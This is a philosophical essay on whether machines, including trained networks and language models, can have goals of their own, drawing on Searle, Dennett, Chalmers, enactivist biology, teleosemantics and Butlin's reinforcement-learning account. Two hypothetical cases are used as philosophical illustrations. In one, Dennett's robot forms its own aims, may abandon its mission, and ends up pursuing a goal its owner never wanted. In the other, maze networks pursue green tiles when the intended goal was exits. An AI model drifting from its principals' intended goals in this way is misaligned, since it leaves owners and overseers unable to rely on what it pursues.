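Chalmers concedes that Putnam's argument can be repaired for tables that have no inputs and whose states have no parts, but he takes this as a reason not to model minds with such tables. He also concedes that no single computation is the one an object performs, since the computer on his desk runs a text editor and a clock program at once. But we don't choose which computations an object performs, and most objects don't perform the text editor's. So step 7 seems false of any computation complex enough to be a candidate for a desire.

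### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tries to show that computation is observer-relative without relying on examples of rocks or walls. He notes that the paper doesn't necessarily reflect his employer's views. He starts from the usual definition of implementation, in which a mapping f takes physical states to formal ones, and asks where f and the formal states come from.

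Lerchner argues that symbols come from a creature with experiences, which he calls the mapmaker. To form a concept such as red, the mapmaker has to experience many red things and extract what they have in common. It then assigns physical tokens, such as voltages, to its concepts. Lerchner calls this step alphabetization and distinguishes it from discretization, the ordinary physical process by which a transistor settles near 5 volts. He thinks that only a mapmaker can make every voltage in some range count as the symbol "1". A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts within that range alters the circuit's physical state but not the computation. If computation needs a mapmaker, and a mapmaker needs experience, then computation can't be what produces experience in the first place.

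He illustrates this with a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Under one mapping the series is a melody, under another it is the same melody backwards, and under a third it is a stream of stock prices. Nothing in the voltages makes one mapping more correct than the others.

He also answers several objections in advance:

- Wetness emerges from water molecules, so perhaps consciousness emerges from complex computation. Lerchner replies that wetness emerges from what the molecules physically do, whereas a computation is a description, and a longer description doesn't turn into the thing it describes.
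- Neural networks don't work with symbols as older AI programs did. He points out that they store their values as floating-point numbers, which come from a finite set of symbols, and says that even an analogue chip needs someone to treat its states as readings.
- The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defines computation by a mechanism's own functional organization, with no mention of meaning. Lerchner thinks someone still has to decide which physical states to group together.
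- A robot's sensors and limbs connect its symbols to the world. Lerchner accepts that they help to fix what the symbols refer to, but says that a weather model with live sensors still isn't the atmosphere.

The melody example shows less than it is meant to. The device takes no inputs and goes through a single sequence of states, and Chalmers already concedes that mappings are easy to find for such devices. Renaming the voltages also doesn't change which of them cause which. Chalmers deliberately keeps meaning out of his definition of computation, so he can agree that the device's structure doesn't determine whether its states are about notes or prices. The grouping of voltages doesn't seem to require a mapmaker either, because if the next gate does the same thing at 2.0 volts as at 2.1, the two are equivalent within the circuit itself.

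### Does the argument apply to goals?

Lerchner's conclusion is about experience. On agency, he says only that scientists should keep "simulated agency (teleonomy)" separate from "the physical instantiation of a subject (teleology)". Biologists use "teleonomy" to mean organization that serves an end without any mind intending it. Lerchner expects highly capable artificial general intelligence to be a sophisticated tool that feels nothing, but he doesn't deny that such a tool could keep pursuing an outcome despite repeated obstacles.

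It isn't clear why Lerchner calls this agency "simulated". By his own definitions, a simulation manipulates physical tokens to track relations between concepts, while an instantiation replicates the dynamics of the process. His example of a simulation is a graphics chip that models photosynthesis and makes no glucose. In the thermostat with transistors, the room cools, a voltage crosses a threshold, a relay closes, the boiler lights and the room warms up. Every step is what Lerchner calls vehicle causality, meaning that the voltages have their effects whatever they stand for. If the manual swapped the labels ON and OFF, the room would stay just as warm. So by Lerchner's own test, the thermostat's control of the temperature is real, as long as the boiler is connected.

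Suppose a goal, in the broadest sense, is a pattern of physical control that corrects departures from some outcome across a range of disturbances. Step 7 and the mapmaker argument don't apply to goals of this kind, because the corrections happen whether or not anyone interprets them. The Chinese room doesn't apply either, because a controller needn't understand anything. Such a goal needs physical causal powers, but only the power to detect departures and counteract them, which metal strips, transistors and clerks all have.

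Searle would say that goals like a thermostat's are derived or as-if, and that once we credit thermostats with beliefs, "the mind is everywhere". But one can say that a thermostat controls the temperature without saying it has a mind. His argument matters for richer states, such as wanting to see one's sister, which seem to need content that is the system's own. In 2014 he argued that computers can't have dangerous motives. Whether that follows depends on whether the danger requires these richer states or only goals like a thermostat's.

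### The robot and its sleeping owner

Daniel Dennett attacked the idea of original intentionality in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988). He begins with the coin detector in an American drinks machine. The detector goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter, and if a metal slug triggers that state, the machine has made a mistake. But if someone installs the machine in Panama, where the quarter-balboa is the same size and weight as a US quarter, accepting a US quarter becomes the mistake, even though nothing inside the detector has changed. Dennett concludes that what the state means depends on what people use the detector for, and he claims that the same rules of interpretation apply to human beings.

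Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can get there only by hibernating in a refrigerated capsule. The fullest version of this thought experiment is in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A fixed installation couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway through it, so the owner builds a giant robot to carry the capsule and find energy for it. Because nobody can foresee four centuries of trouble, the robot has to work out its own subsidiary goals from its main goal of keeping the owner alive until 2401. Other people have built robots for the same purpose, so it also has to judge when to cooperate and whom to trust. It may judge badly, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission or do something suicidal.

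If artefacts have only derived intentionality, all of the robot's purposes must come from its owner, even those that endanger the owner. Dennett calls this view client centrism and points out that it applies to the owner too. He follows the biologist Richard Dawkins in seeing people as survival machines that natural selection designed to preserve their genes. By the same reasoning, the owner's purposes are merely derived from those of the genes. Dennett prefers to say that the robot's purposes and ours are real even though they come from somewhere else.

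Dennett says that Searle and the philosopher Jerry Fodor accept that such a robot could exist and deny only that its intentionality would be real. Searle's 1980 paper suggests how he would defend this. He says there that a man-made machine could think if it duplicated the relevant causes, so his objection would be that the robot gets its purposes only from a program. On this view, a robot with the brain's causal powers could have original purposes even though somebody built it to guard a capsule.

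He could also deny that genes have any purposes to pass on. The owner wants to wake up in 2401 and can give that aim to a machine, but genes want nothing. Natural selection caused the novelist to have a brain, which on Searle's view produces its own desires, including one about a novel that has nothing to do with her genes. I think a thing can derive meaning only from a source that already has it, and something can cause a brain to exist without having any meaning to pass on.

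This seems a good answer to the comparison with genes. Dennett can resist it only because he thinks that treating natural selection as having reasons is as legitimate as treating people that way, and that no "deeper facts" determine what anyone's thoughts mean. A reader who rejects those claims can accept that evolution built us and still think our purposes are original.

The robot's changes of plan are harder for Searle to account for. A series of misjudgements could lead it to spend a hundred years guarding a lighthouse in Patagonia, which nobody, including its owner, ever wanted. The robot didn't get that aim from anyone, so Searle would have to call it as-if, like the river's wish to reach the sea. But the aim explains where the capsule is, which repairs the robot makes and which other robots it drives away. Even if the brain's causal powers would add something to that aim, the robot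 can guard the lighthouse without that addition.

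## Do goals require a living thing that maintains itself?

If Dennett's robot ran out of power beside its lighthouse, it could stand there for ten years and go back on guard as soon as someone recharged it. A cell that stops working usually starts to fall apart. Because of this difference, several philosophers and biologists think a thing has goals of its own only if it must keep producing its own parts to go on existing. Only then, they argue, can success and failure matter to the thing itself.

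### From metabolism to closure

The philosopher Hans Jonas based the view on metabolism. An organism lasts by constantly replacing its material while keeping its form, unlike a statue, which lasts because its marble stays in place. Jonas inferred that every organism has at least one goal, to continue existing. He also thought that an organism has an identity of its own, whereas an artefact's identity depends on the people who recognize it.

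In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described this kind of organization more exactly and called it autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that make components. Those components keep regenerating the network and mark it off from its surroundings as a unit. In a cell, for example, metabolism makes the membrane, which holds in the chemicals that metabolism needs.

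Maturana and Varela originally regarded systems that produce themselves as machines without purposes, but Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) argue that a system that produces itself thereby has the purpose of maintaining itself, and that this makes some things in its surroundings good for it and others bad. They reject the common view that organisms only appear to have purposes.

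Autopoiesis is a rather abstract notion, as Bich and Arnellos (2012) concede in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*. Later theorists, including Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, have proposed that organizational closure holds such a system together. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) use enzymes to explain closure in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. An enzyme changes the speed of a reaction without being altered by it, so it is a constraint on the reaction rather than raw material. But the cell has to keep replenishing its enzymes through reactions that other enzymes control. Closure means that the constraints together channel the cell's chemistry in a way that renews them. The energy for this still has to come from outside. A candle flame also needs fuel, and it even melts the wax that feeds it, but it lacks closure because it doesn't make its own wick.

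### A bacterium swims toward sugar

The usual example is a bacterium in water that has more sugar in some places than others. The bacterium senses only whether the concentration rises or falls as it swims and, as Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point out in *Defining Agency* (2009), has no information about where it is. It changes direction less often when the concentration rises, so on the whole it moves toward more sugar. Sugar then crosses its membrane, and its metabolism gets energy and building material from the sugar. The cell uses these to repair its membrane and make new enzymes, sensors and flagella (the rotating filaments it swims with), so swimming helps to maintain the cell.

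Suppose a chemist adds a compound that triggers the bacterium's sensors but that its enzymes can't break down. The bacterium swims toward the compound and starves. Its sensors and flagella worked as usual, and it broke no law of physics, but it went to the wrong place. This is a failure even if no observer sets a standard, because the bacterium needs food to go on existing and didn't find any. A planet can't fail in this way, and neither can a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The marble just reaches equilibrium, whereas a cell in equilibrium with its surroundings is dead. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) therefore describes agents as systems in which goals take the place of equilibria.

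This reasoning has a gap, because a cell's need for sugar doesn't show that it aims at sugar, any more than an engine's need for oil shows that it aims at oil. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, finds a problematic ambiguity in how this tradition defines value and normativity. It is easy to confuse what is good for the cell with what the cell aims at. To close the gap, the theory's defenders have to describe what the cell does to meet its needs.

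### What does it take to be an agent?

Barandiaran and colleagues propose three conditions for agency. A system has individuality if it marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity. It has interactional asymmetry if it is an active source of its interaction with the environment. It has normativity if it regulates that interaction by norms that come from its own organization. They apply the conditions to five cases:

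| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Does the interaction meet its own norms? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

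Asymmetry is the hardest of these to define. It can't be a matter of who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. And someone who dives off a cliff falls in almost the same way as someone who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues write the difference like this:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p ∈ Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The top two equations treat agent and environment alike, but in the bottom one the agent's own state changes p, one of those conditions, during some period T. Unlike the person who slips, the diver makes such a change by using her muscles to go from standing on rock to falling freely, after which gravity pulls her down.

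They admit that the modeller often decides what counts as a condition and what counts as an ordinary variable, which is awkward for a theory meant to identify agents without an observer's help.

Their full definition requires a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation. The system must also adjust its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep the network going. The definition doesn't mention life, and they conclude that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Self-sustaining habits or patterns of brain activity might also qualify.

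### Why a simulated cell has nothing to lose

In a molecule-by-molecule computer simulation of the bacterium, the simulated enzymes depend on the metabolism, which depends on the membrane, and if the sugar runs out, they all fail together. The pattern of interactions is the same as in the cell. But the cell's enzymes help make other enzymes, whereas in the computer one stored number makes another go up, and the memory chips that hold both numbers were there beforehand. The simulated sugar doesn't power the processor either. If the simulated bacterium starves, the computer keeps drawing current and can run the program again.

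So self-production depends on material, as digestion does, because it needs parts that physically make and repair one another. That means it isn't an organizational invariant in Chalmers's sense. But it doesn't have to depend on carbon. A machine made of metal and plastic could be self-producing if it gathered its own energy and built its own replacement parts.

Jaeger and colleagues go further and argue that only organisms, not algorithms or machines, are true agents. An organism lives among indefinitely many things that might be relevant to it, and its goals determine which ones are. Jaeger and colleagues think a system can have goals of its own only if it produces itself, since a system that can't perish or suffer damage has no reason to act. An algorithm, by contrast, works on a problem that somebody else has defined. Following the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, they add that no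 algorithm can completely capture an organism, because an organism's parts produce one another in a circle.

Even if Rosen was right, his conclusion only rules out a perfect simulation of an organism, and a computer might have goals without being a copy of anything alive. The point about relevance is more serious, but a system can be good at telling what matters to a task that somebody else set. As Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) describe in *Transforming Agency*, many people thought that open conversation required an embodied common sense that no machine could have, but language models have since held such conversations. Jaeger and colleagues can still make the narrower claim that the task isn't the machine's own.

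### Language models

Barandiaran and Almendros defend roughly that claim by applying the three conditions to language models. They argue that a model lacks individuality because people build and maintain it, and its hardware is indifferent to what it processes, "or even to the fact that no processing takes place". It lacks normativity because developers choose the error function that training reduces, and the model runs no risk of falling apart if it answers badly. It partly meets the asymmetry condition. It waits for a prompt, but its output feeds back into its input, and developers can add memory, planning and tools that let it steer much more of the exchange. Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model a "library-that-talks", not an agent.

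Some of their evidence is weaker than their conclusion requires. They say that a model never realizes its mistake unless prompted, yet they report that developers now build self-evaluation into reasoning models. They also say that a model's activity doesn't directly affect the model. That is true of a finished model answering questions, but in reinforcement learning the model's answers help determine how its parameters change.

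However, neither of these facts gives the model anything to lose. A model can run on the same servers whether or not it corrects its mistakes. The company may retire a model that doesn't, but then the company is doing the maintaining, much as the kitten's mother does the warming.

### Seth's claim is about consciousness

The neuroscientist Anil Seth draws on much of the same biology in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He contrasts cells, which regenerate their own material, with a factory that makes cars but doesn't make itself. He concludes that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He allows that life need not be carbon-based.

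Seth doesn't make this claim about goals. He adopts a definition of intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Because intelligence is about what a system does, he thinks a sufficiently accurate simulation of it may be actual intelligence, although silicon might be unable to reproduce some biological forms. He doesn't extend this to consciousness, because a simulation would be guaranteed to be conscious only if computation were enough for consciousness, which he doubts.

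So Seth could be right and an unconscious AI system could still pursue goals in the broad sense. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel describes two systems that learn, cooperate and weigh short-term gains against long-term goals, though only one is conscious. He presents them as a challenge for one kind of biological naturalism, because consciousness would then have no important psychological role. The example is compatible with both systems having goals, unless wanting requires feeling.

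Commentators on Seth's article disagree about how much of it to accept. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth was probably wrong to base it on predictive processing, the theory that brains work by predicting their sensory input and correcting the errors. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that many of the properties Seth discusses merely happen to be unique to living things currently. If self-maintenance was useful in evolution, engineers may find it useful too and build it into machines. A biological naturalist would then have to count those machines as alive or appeal to whatever properties they still lacked. This objection is less of a problem for the corresponding view about goals, because Barandiaran and colleagues already accept that a machine could qualify.

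### Goals that work against survival

The novelist might go without proper meals and sleep for months to finish her book. Other people go on hunger strike, or plant trees whose shade they won't live to enjoy. These goals are hard to explain if every goal comes from the need to stay alive.

Defenders of the view accept that some goals don't serve survival. Jonas held that mere duration was never the point, and that one has to ask "duration of what?". Barandiaran and Almendros say a person is also a mesh of habits that sustains itself through action and has its own norms. A novelist sustains herself as a novelist by writing, even if the writing ruins her health.

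That works for her, but it makes the theory much looser. Smoking sustains itself about as well as any habit does, so by this theory it should give the smoker a norm, yet his goal may be to quit. A defender can reply that quitting serves a wider network of plans that the smoker identifies with. But unless the defender specifies in advance which network counts as the self, the theory can accommodate any goal.

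Counting habits as self-maintaining also makes it harder to exclude software. If a pattern of behaviour can maintain itself, then perhaps a pattern in an AI system could too, provided that it would fade without use. Barandiaran and colleagues would probably welcome this, since they suggested in 2009 that robots offered a chance to study agency based on habits instead of metabolism.

### Tadpoles and lawnmowers

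The biologist Michael Levin attributes goals to things much smaller than whole animals. When his group disturbed the development of tadpoles' faces, misplaced eyes and jaws moved along unusual routes and mostly ended up in roughly normal positions. Levin treats the normal face as the tissue's goal because the tissue reaches it from abnormal starting points. He takes a similar approach to xenobots, small organisms assembled from frog cells, which move around and can sweep loose cells into piles.

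These systems are all made of living cells, so they don't refute the view that goals require self-production. But to pass Levin's test, a system only has to reach an outcome despite interference, and a thermostat could pass an easy version of it. A defender of the self-production view can answer that a normal face is a goal because the frog needs one to eat, but it is harder to explain why a xenobot needs a pile of cells.

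Levin gives some weight to material, since Seth cites him for the idea that living matter may have abilities that silicon can't match. The commentary *Diverse Intelligence* is more permissive, at least about consciousness. It argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material and unexpected abilities in very simple systems make it unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of.

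Robots that manage their own energy are a more direct test. Some robot lawnmowers drive back to a charging station when the battery runs low. Driving requires charge and recharging requires driving, so each process sustains the other, and the mower adjusts its behaviour to keep both going. This comes close to meeting the 2009 definition, if the definition is taken literally.

Defenders can reply that the mower's designers fixed the battery level at which it turns back, and Barandiaran and colleagues treat a subsystem that follows a fixed rule, regardless of the whole system's state, as an outside constraint on that system. They can also point out that a mower with a flat battery is still a mower, but this isn't decisive, because some bacteria survive for years as dormant spores. The best reply is that the mower maintains its charge but doesn't make its motor, blades or any other part of itself.

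Engineers could narrow that gap by giving the mower a workshop where it could make its own spare parts. On this view, it would gradually acquire goals of its own, since its existence would come to depend on its work. But it could still cut the grass just as it did before the upgrade, when it already steered around the flowerbeds and went back for patches it had missed.

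## Do goals depend on a system's history or surroundings?

Suppose a factory makes two lawnmowers that match atom for atom. If goals depend only on organization, causal powers or self-maintenance, the two mowers have the same goals or none. Many philosophers would still allow for a difference, because they think that what a state is for, or what it is about, depends partly on where it came from or what surrounds it. If that is true of goals, then having a goal is less like computing or being wet than like being a genuine Château Latour, which depends on where the wine was made.

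### Purposes from selection

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Pumping is its function and the thump is a side effect, and a popular explanation is that there are hearts because hearts pump. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Larry Wright was the first philosopher to develop this idea fully, in the 1970s. On his analysis, the function of X is Z if and only if

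1. Z is a result of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

This account counts too many effects as functions. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip is there because it lets the current through, but letting the current through isn't its function. Later theorists, including Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, therefore require a process of selection. For Neander, a body part's function is whatever earlier parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind it.

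Something can have a function of this kind and fail to perform it. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any. If a state's causal role consists only of what the state is actually disposed to do, the state can't fail to perform that role, though some functionalists avoid this problem by appealing to the state's normal role.

David Papineau applies the idea to desires, holding that a desire is for the effect that made past selection favour it. If a desire spread because it got people fed, it is a desire for food. On his view, beliefs get their content from desires. If a desire for food and a belief together send someone to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because only then will the trip satisfy the desire. Papineau can therefore define desires first, whereas Lewis had to define beliefs and desires together.

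But people often want sex without wanting babies, even though selection rewarded babies. And a novelist's desire to finish her book didn't help anyone's ancestors have more children. Papineau can reply that she builds this new desire out of concepts that got their content from older beliefs and desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he would then have to explain why some desires get their content from their parts and others directly from selection.

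Selection theorists also disagree about what a state was selected for. A frog flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Millikan looks at the system that uses the frog's visual state to catch prey. That system helped frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped, so she takes the state to be about frog food. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) treats monkeys' alarm calls similarly, taking a call's content to depend on how the monkeys that hear it behave. Neander, writing about toads, thinks the visual state represents something small, dark and moving, because its function is to respond to such things.

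Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan with an example about imaginary animals called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red. Those with the mutation enjoy seeing red so much that they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan's theory implies that the kimu's new state is about places without snorf, and she accepts this. Pietroski thinks it is about red. Most kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly run to join them.

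Fred Dretske relies on learning instead of evolution, at least for states whose content explains behaviour. Suppose a bird tries pecking at red pellets and likes the taste. It has a visual state that correlates with red pellets, and it learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because of the correlation. For Dretske, the state then counts as something like a belief that red pellets are there, and the pecking as an action. Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning rather than evolution or design. One answer is that otherwise thermostats would perform actions, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, calls this answer simple but unsatisfying.

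### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning kills him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy articles. Neither selection nor learning produced Swampman, so if desires get their content from those processes, he wants nothing and isn't looking for food when he opens the fridge.

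Many people find this absurd, but some selection theorists accept it. Butlin agrees with Millikan that such a replica wouldn't immediately be an agent. These theorists usually say they are describing what desires really are, which everyday experience needn't reveal, just as people could recognize water long before anyone knew it was H2O. The essay *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* suggests that our intuitions about Swampman arise partly because he is so improbable. By luck, he would have lungs suited to the local air and speak like the people around him. Normally, such a good fit would be excellent evidence of a long history.

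Others, such as Nicholas Shea, loosen the historical condition. Shea allows a feature to get its function by helping an organism to persist, so Swampman's appetite could acquire one after keeping him alive for a while. Swampman would also learn. Once he had tried two cafés and gone back to the better one, some of his states would have the kind of history that Dretske requires. But on these accounts he still wouldn't want anything on the first morning. To give him desires immediately, a theorist would have to appeal to what he is disposed to do now, and then history would no longer be necessary.

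It seems harder to accept that Swampman has no desires than that his organs have no functions. If he finds the front door locked, he looks for a key under the mat, and if it isn't there he tries a window. In anyone else, a desire to get in would explain this behaviour. A selection theorist can say that Swampman has only a state resembling that desire, but that state explains his behaviour equally well.

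Unlike an accidental duplicate, a trained AI model copied to another server has its structure because training shaped the original. The copy could therefore inherit the original's functions, much as a newborn's heart has a function because of what its ancestors' hearts did.

### Is training a kind of selection?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training, like evolution, can produce functions. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, which measures the network's errors. Configurations that reduce the loss tend to survive, as traits that increase fitness do in evolution, so they take a configuration's function to be its role in reducing the loss. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas training changes the weights in whichever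 direction lowers the loss, but they don't think this difference matters.

Their main target is the claim that a system trained to predict the next word can't represent anything else. They reply that it is easier to predict the next word of a physics textbook if you keep track of some physics, so training on words may select for states that track the world. (They leave open whether language models also have the dispositions to act that desires require.)

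Training also differs from evolution because it alters a single network instead of selecting among many rivals. But Justin Garson has proposed a looser notion of selection, under which a process can count if it retains some things rather than others, even if nothing reproduces, and training would qualify. Another objection is that engineers choose the loss, so any resulting purposes may really be theirs. But a program selects the changes to the weights, without anyone reviewing each one, and its criterion may not match what the engineers intended.

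Butlin accepts that training can create functions but denies that having a function is enough for having a goal. A heart has a function but isn't an agent. His main example is AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, it receives an image and outputs a label, and the training algorithm uses the correct label to adjust its weights. AlexNet satisfies Dretske's conditions, since it learns to output "panda" when in a state that correlates with pandas, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

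What AlexNet lacks, Butlin argues, is any sensitivity to what its outputs lead to. Its guess about one image has no effect on which image comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system's output helps determine its next input, and a reward signal reports how well it is doing without saying what it should have done. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step it moves the estimate in the direction of

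R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation.

In a simple example, a system moves along a corridor from A to B, from B to C, and from C to the exit, where it receives a reward of 1. Its value estimates for all the steps start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each update makes the full correction. On the first run, only the estimate for the step out of C changes, rising to 1. On the second, the estimate for the step out of B rises to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. On the third, the estimate for the step out of A rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The system now values the step out of A because it leads toward the exit, even though that step has never earned an immediate reward.

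Butlin thinks a system has goals only if learning of this kind, sensitive to what outputs make possible later, has shaped what it does. He admits that this isn't what we mean when we say that a person has a goal in mind. It is meant as a minimal standard, and it has some notable consequences:

- A system that engineers stop training still has goals, because its past learning still explains what it does.
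- If engineers train a second system to imitate the first by showing it the right move in each situation, the imitator has no goals, even if it always behaves identically.
- A language model trained only to predict text has no goals either, because its predictions during training don't affect what it reads next.

Butlin mentions that developers also fine-tune some language models with reinforcement learning. This training probably meets his condition if the reward is for a whole response, since each word the model produces becomes part of its input for the next.

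The imitator is the hardest of these cases to accept. Butlin grants that its moves also exist because of their consequences, since the system it imitates makes them for that reason. But those consequences affect the imitator only through its training data, while the original's own learning process responded to them.

### Two networks with the same weights

History can also distinguish two systems that both learned by reinforcement. Suppose a laboratory trains two networks to find their way through mazes in which the exit is always the only green tile. One network gets a reward for reaching the exit, the other for reaching a green tile. They start with the same weights and go through the same mazes in the same order, with the same random numbers guiding their exploration. Their rewards always arrive at the same moments, so every adjustment is the same, and ordinary training leaves them with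 identical weights.

The laboratory then stops training and puts each network in a new maze with a grey exit and a green tile at a dead end. Both networks go to the green tile. Has either failed?

Applied to training, Papineau's view implies that the network rewarded for exits has failed, because selection favoured reaching exits, and that the network rewarded for green tiles has succeeded. Millikan's theory seems to distinguish them in the same way. But if the networks detect only colours, Neander's approach suggests that both networks' states represent green tiles, just as the toad's state represents something small and dark.

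Dretske's theory has trouble answering, because during training the relevant state indicated exits exactly when it indicated green tiles. He noticed the same problem with bacteria that use tiny magnets to swim down into oxygen-free mud. The magnets' function could be to indicate either oxygen-free mud or magnetic north. Butlin's account implies that both networks have goals, since both learned which moves lead to reward, but it doesn't obviously settle whether those goals are exits or green tiles.

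The engineer's intentions could complicate this further. Perhaps the person who wrote the second program also wanted a network that finds exits, and rewarded green tiles because they were easier to detect. On Papineau's theory, the network's goal would then be to reach green tiles, but someone who thinks artefacts have only derived purposes would probably say its goal is to reach exits.

If someone mixed up the two files, nobody could tell them apart from the weights or from any test of behaviour, though some proposed tests of goal-directedness also use information about how a policy was produced. The networks would diverge if the laboratory resumed training in the new mazes, but only because they would be connected to different reward programs. If the laboratory swapped the programs, each network would change in the direction the other would have taken. So a network's history can help us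 judge whether it is doing what training selected it to do, but once we have the weights, the history doesn't help us predict where the network will go.

### Quarters, balboas and boilers

A system's surroundings can matter even if its history doesn't, and sometimes the two conflict. The coin detector that Dennett moved to Panama, which he calls a two-bitser, was stamped "Model A Two-bitser" at its American factory. Dennett holds that its present use determines what it is for. If its original design did, it would make a mistake every time a customer in Panama bought a drink with local money.

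Dennett also thinks that sometimes nothing determines what a word or a goal refers to. He imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for an explosive gas in their marshes. The gas has always been methane, but when a visitor shows them some acetylene, they call it glug too. Dennett doubts that there is any fact about whether they are wrong until they learn enough chemistry to tell the gases apart. By the same reasoning, there may be no fact about whether a network that has only ever seen green exits is looking for exits or for green.

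Dennett uses the thermostat to explain why this kind of uncertainty is usually much smaller for people. He suggests replacing the words in its supposed beliefs and desires with letters, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or a boiler. The thermostat "believes" that the A is too F, and if it "wants" the A to be less F, it does K. As with the clerk's card, only the connections to a heat sensor and a boiler make these beliefs and desires about a room rather than a tank of water or the speed of a train.

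Then he adds more connections. The thermostat gets an eye that can see people huddling and shivering, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It chooses its own fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition rules out some interpretations of the letters, because an interpretation now has to fit all the connections. Whatever the A lacks must be scarce in Winnipeg in winter and supplied by burning fuel, and people must shiver when they have too little of it, so a half-empty water tank doesn't fit.

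The enriched thermostat would also detect being moved. The original could regulate a tank with no internal changes, but the enriched one would detect that it was no longer facing a room and go into a different state. So the richer a system's connections, the more its organization determines which surroundings it could operate in. Dennett thinks that eventually only one interpretation of the system remains in practice, though others are always possible in principle.

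The thermostat's organization would fit an accurate computer simulation of the house in Winnipeg, with simulated people shivering in it, as well as it fits the real house. It would also fit an identical boiler next door, but Dennett says the thermostat's state is about its own boiler simply because it is fastened to that one. He says the same about people. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet that differs from ours only in ways we can't detect, such as the chemistry of what its inhabitants call water. On Dennett's view, someone on Earth who believes that the boiler is on has a belief about the boiler in their own cellar, not the one in their double's cellar on Twin Earth.

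### How much of a goal is inside?

Chalmers's exception for the environment allows for cases like these. His invariance argument covers only what he calls the internal contribution to a mental state, which may include a "narrow" kind of content that doesn't depend on surroundings.

A system's goals depend heavily on its internal organization, which determines how it would respond to any series of inputs, including news that its plan has failed. Its surroundings determine which inputs it gets and what its outputs do. Together, organization and surroundings account for everything the system brings about, without reference to its history. But organization doesn't determine which particular thing a goal concerns or, if selection theorists are right, what counts as achieving it.

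Suppose someone replaces the novelist's manuscript overnight with a perfect duplicate, and she keeps writing in it without noticing. If someone told her, she would demand the original back, because she wants to finish the manuscript she started, not whichever one is on her desk. Her readiness to correct the mistake is part of her organization, even though which manuscript is hers depends on facts about the world.

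A maze network could have something similar if it could read. Suppose a sign at the entrance says the exits are now grey. A network that then walked past the green tile to the grey exit would be better described as looking for exits, even if its training had rewarded it only for green tiles.

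## Is being predictable as a goal-seeker enough to have a goal?

Someone who thinks of the maze network as looking for exits can predict that it will walk past the green tile once the sign says that exits are grey. Dennett thinks that if predictions like this keep working, the network really has the goal, whatever its material or history. Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism.

### One chess program, three predictions

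In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett used a chess-playing computer to distinguish three ways of predicting what something will do. Suppose the computer is playing Black, and White has just left a rook where Black's queen can capture it without losing anything in return.

From the physical stance, you work out the move using the state of the hardware and the laws of physics. You would have to know the charge on every transistor and follow billions of changes. Nobody plays chess this way, but it might be the only way to foresee that an overheating chip will soon shut the machine down.

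From the design stance, you assume that the machine works as its designers intended, and you read the program. Suppose it counts five points for a rook and nine for a queen, looks four moves ahead, and picks the sequence of moves that leaves it with the most points. After an afternoon of working out the moves by hand, you conclude that it will take the rook.

From the intentional stance, you ignore the program and assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will do whatever makes sense in that position. You reach the same conclusion in about a second.

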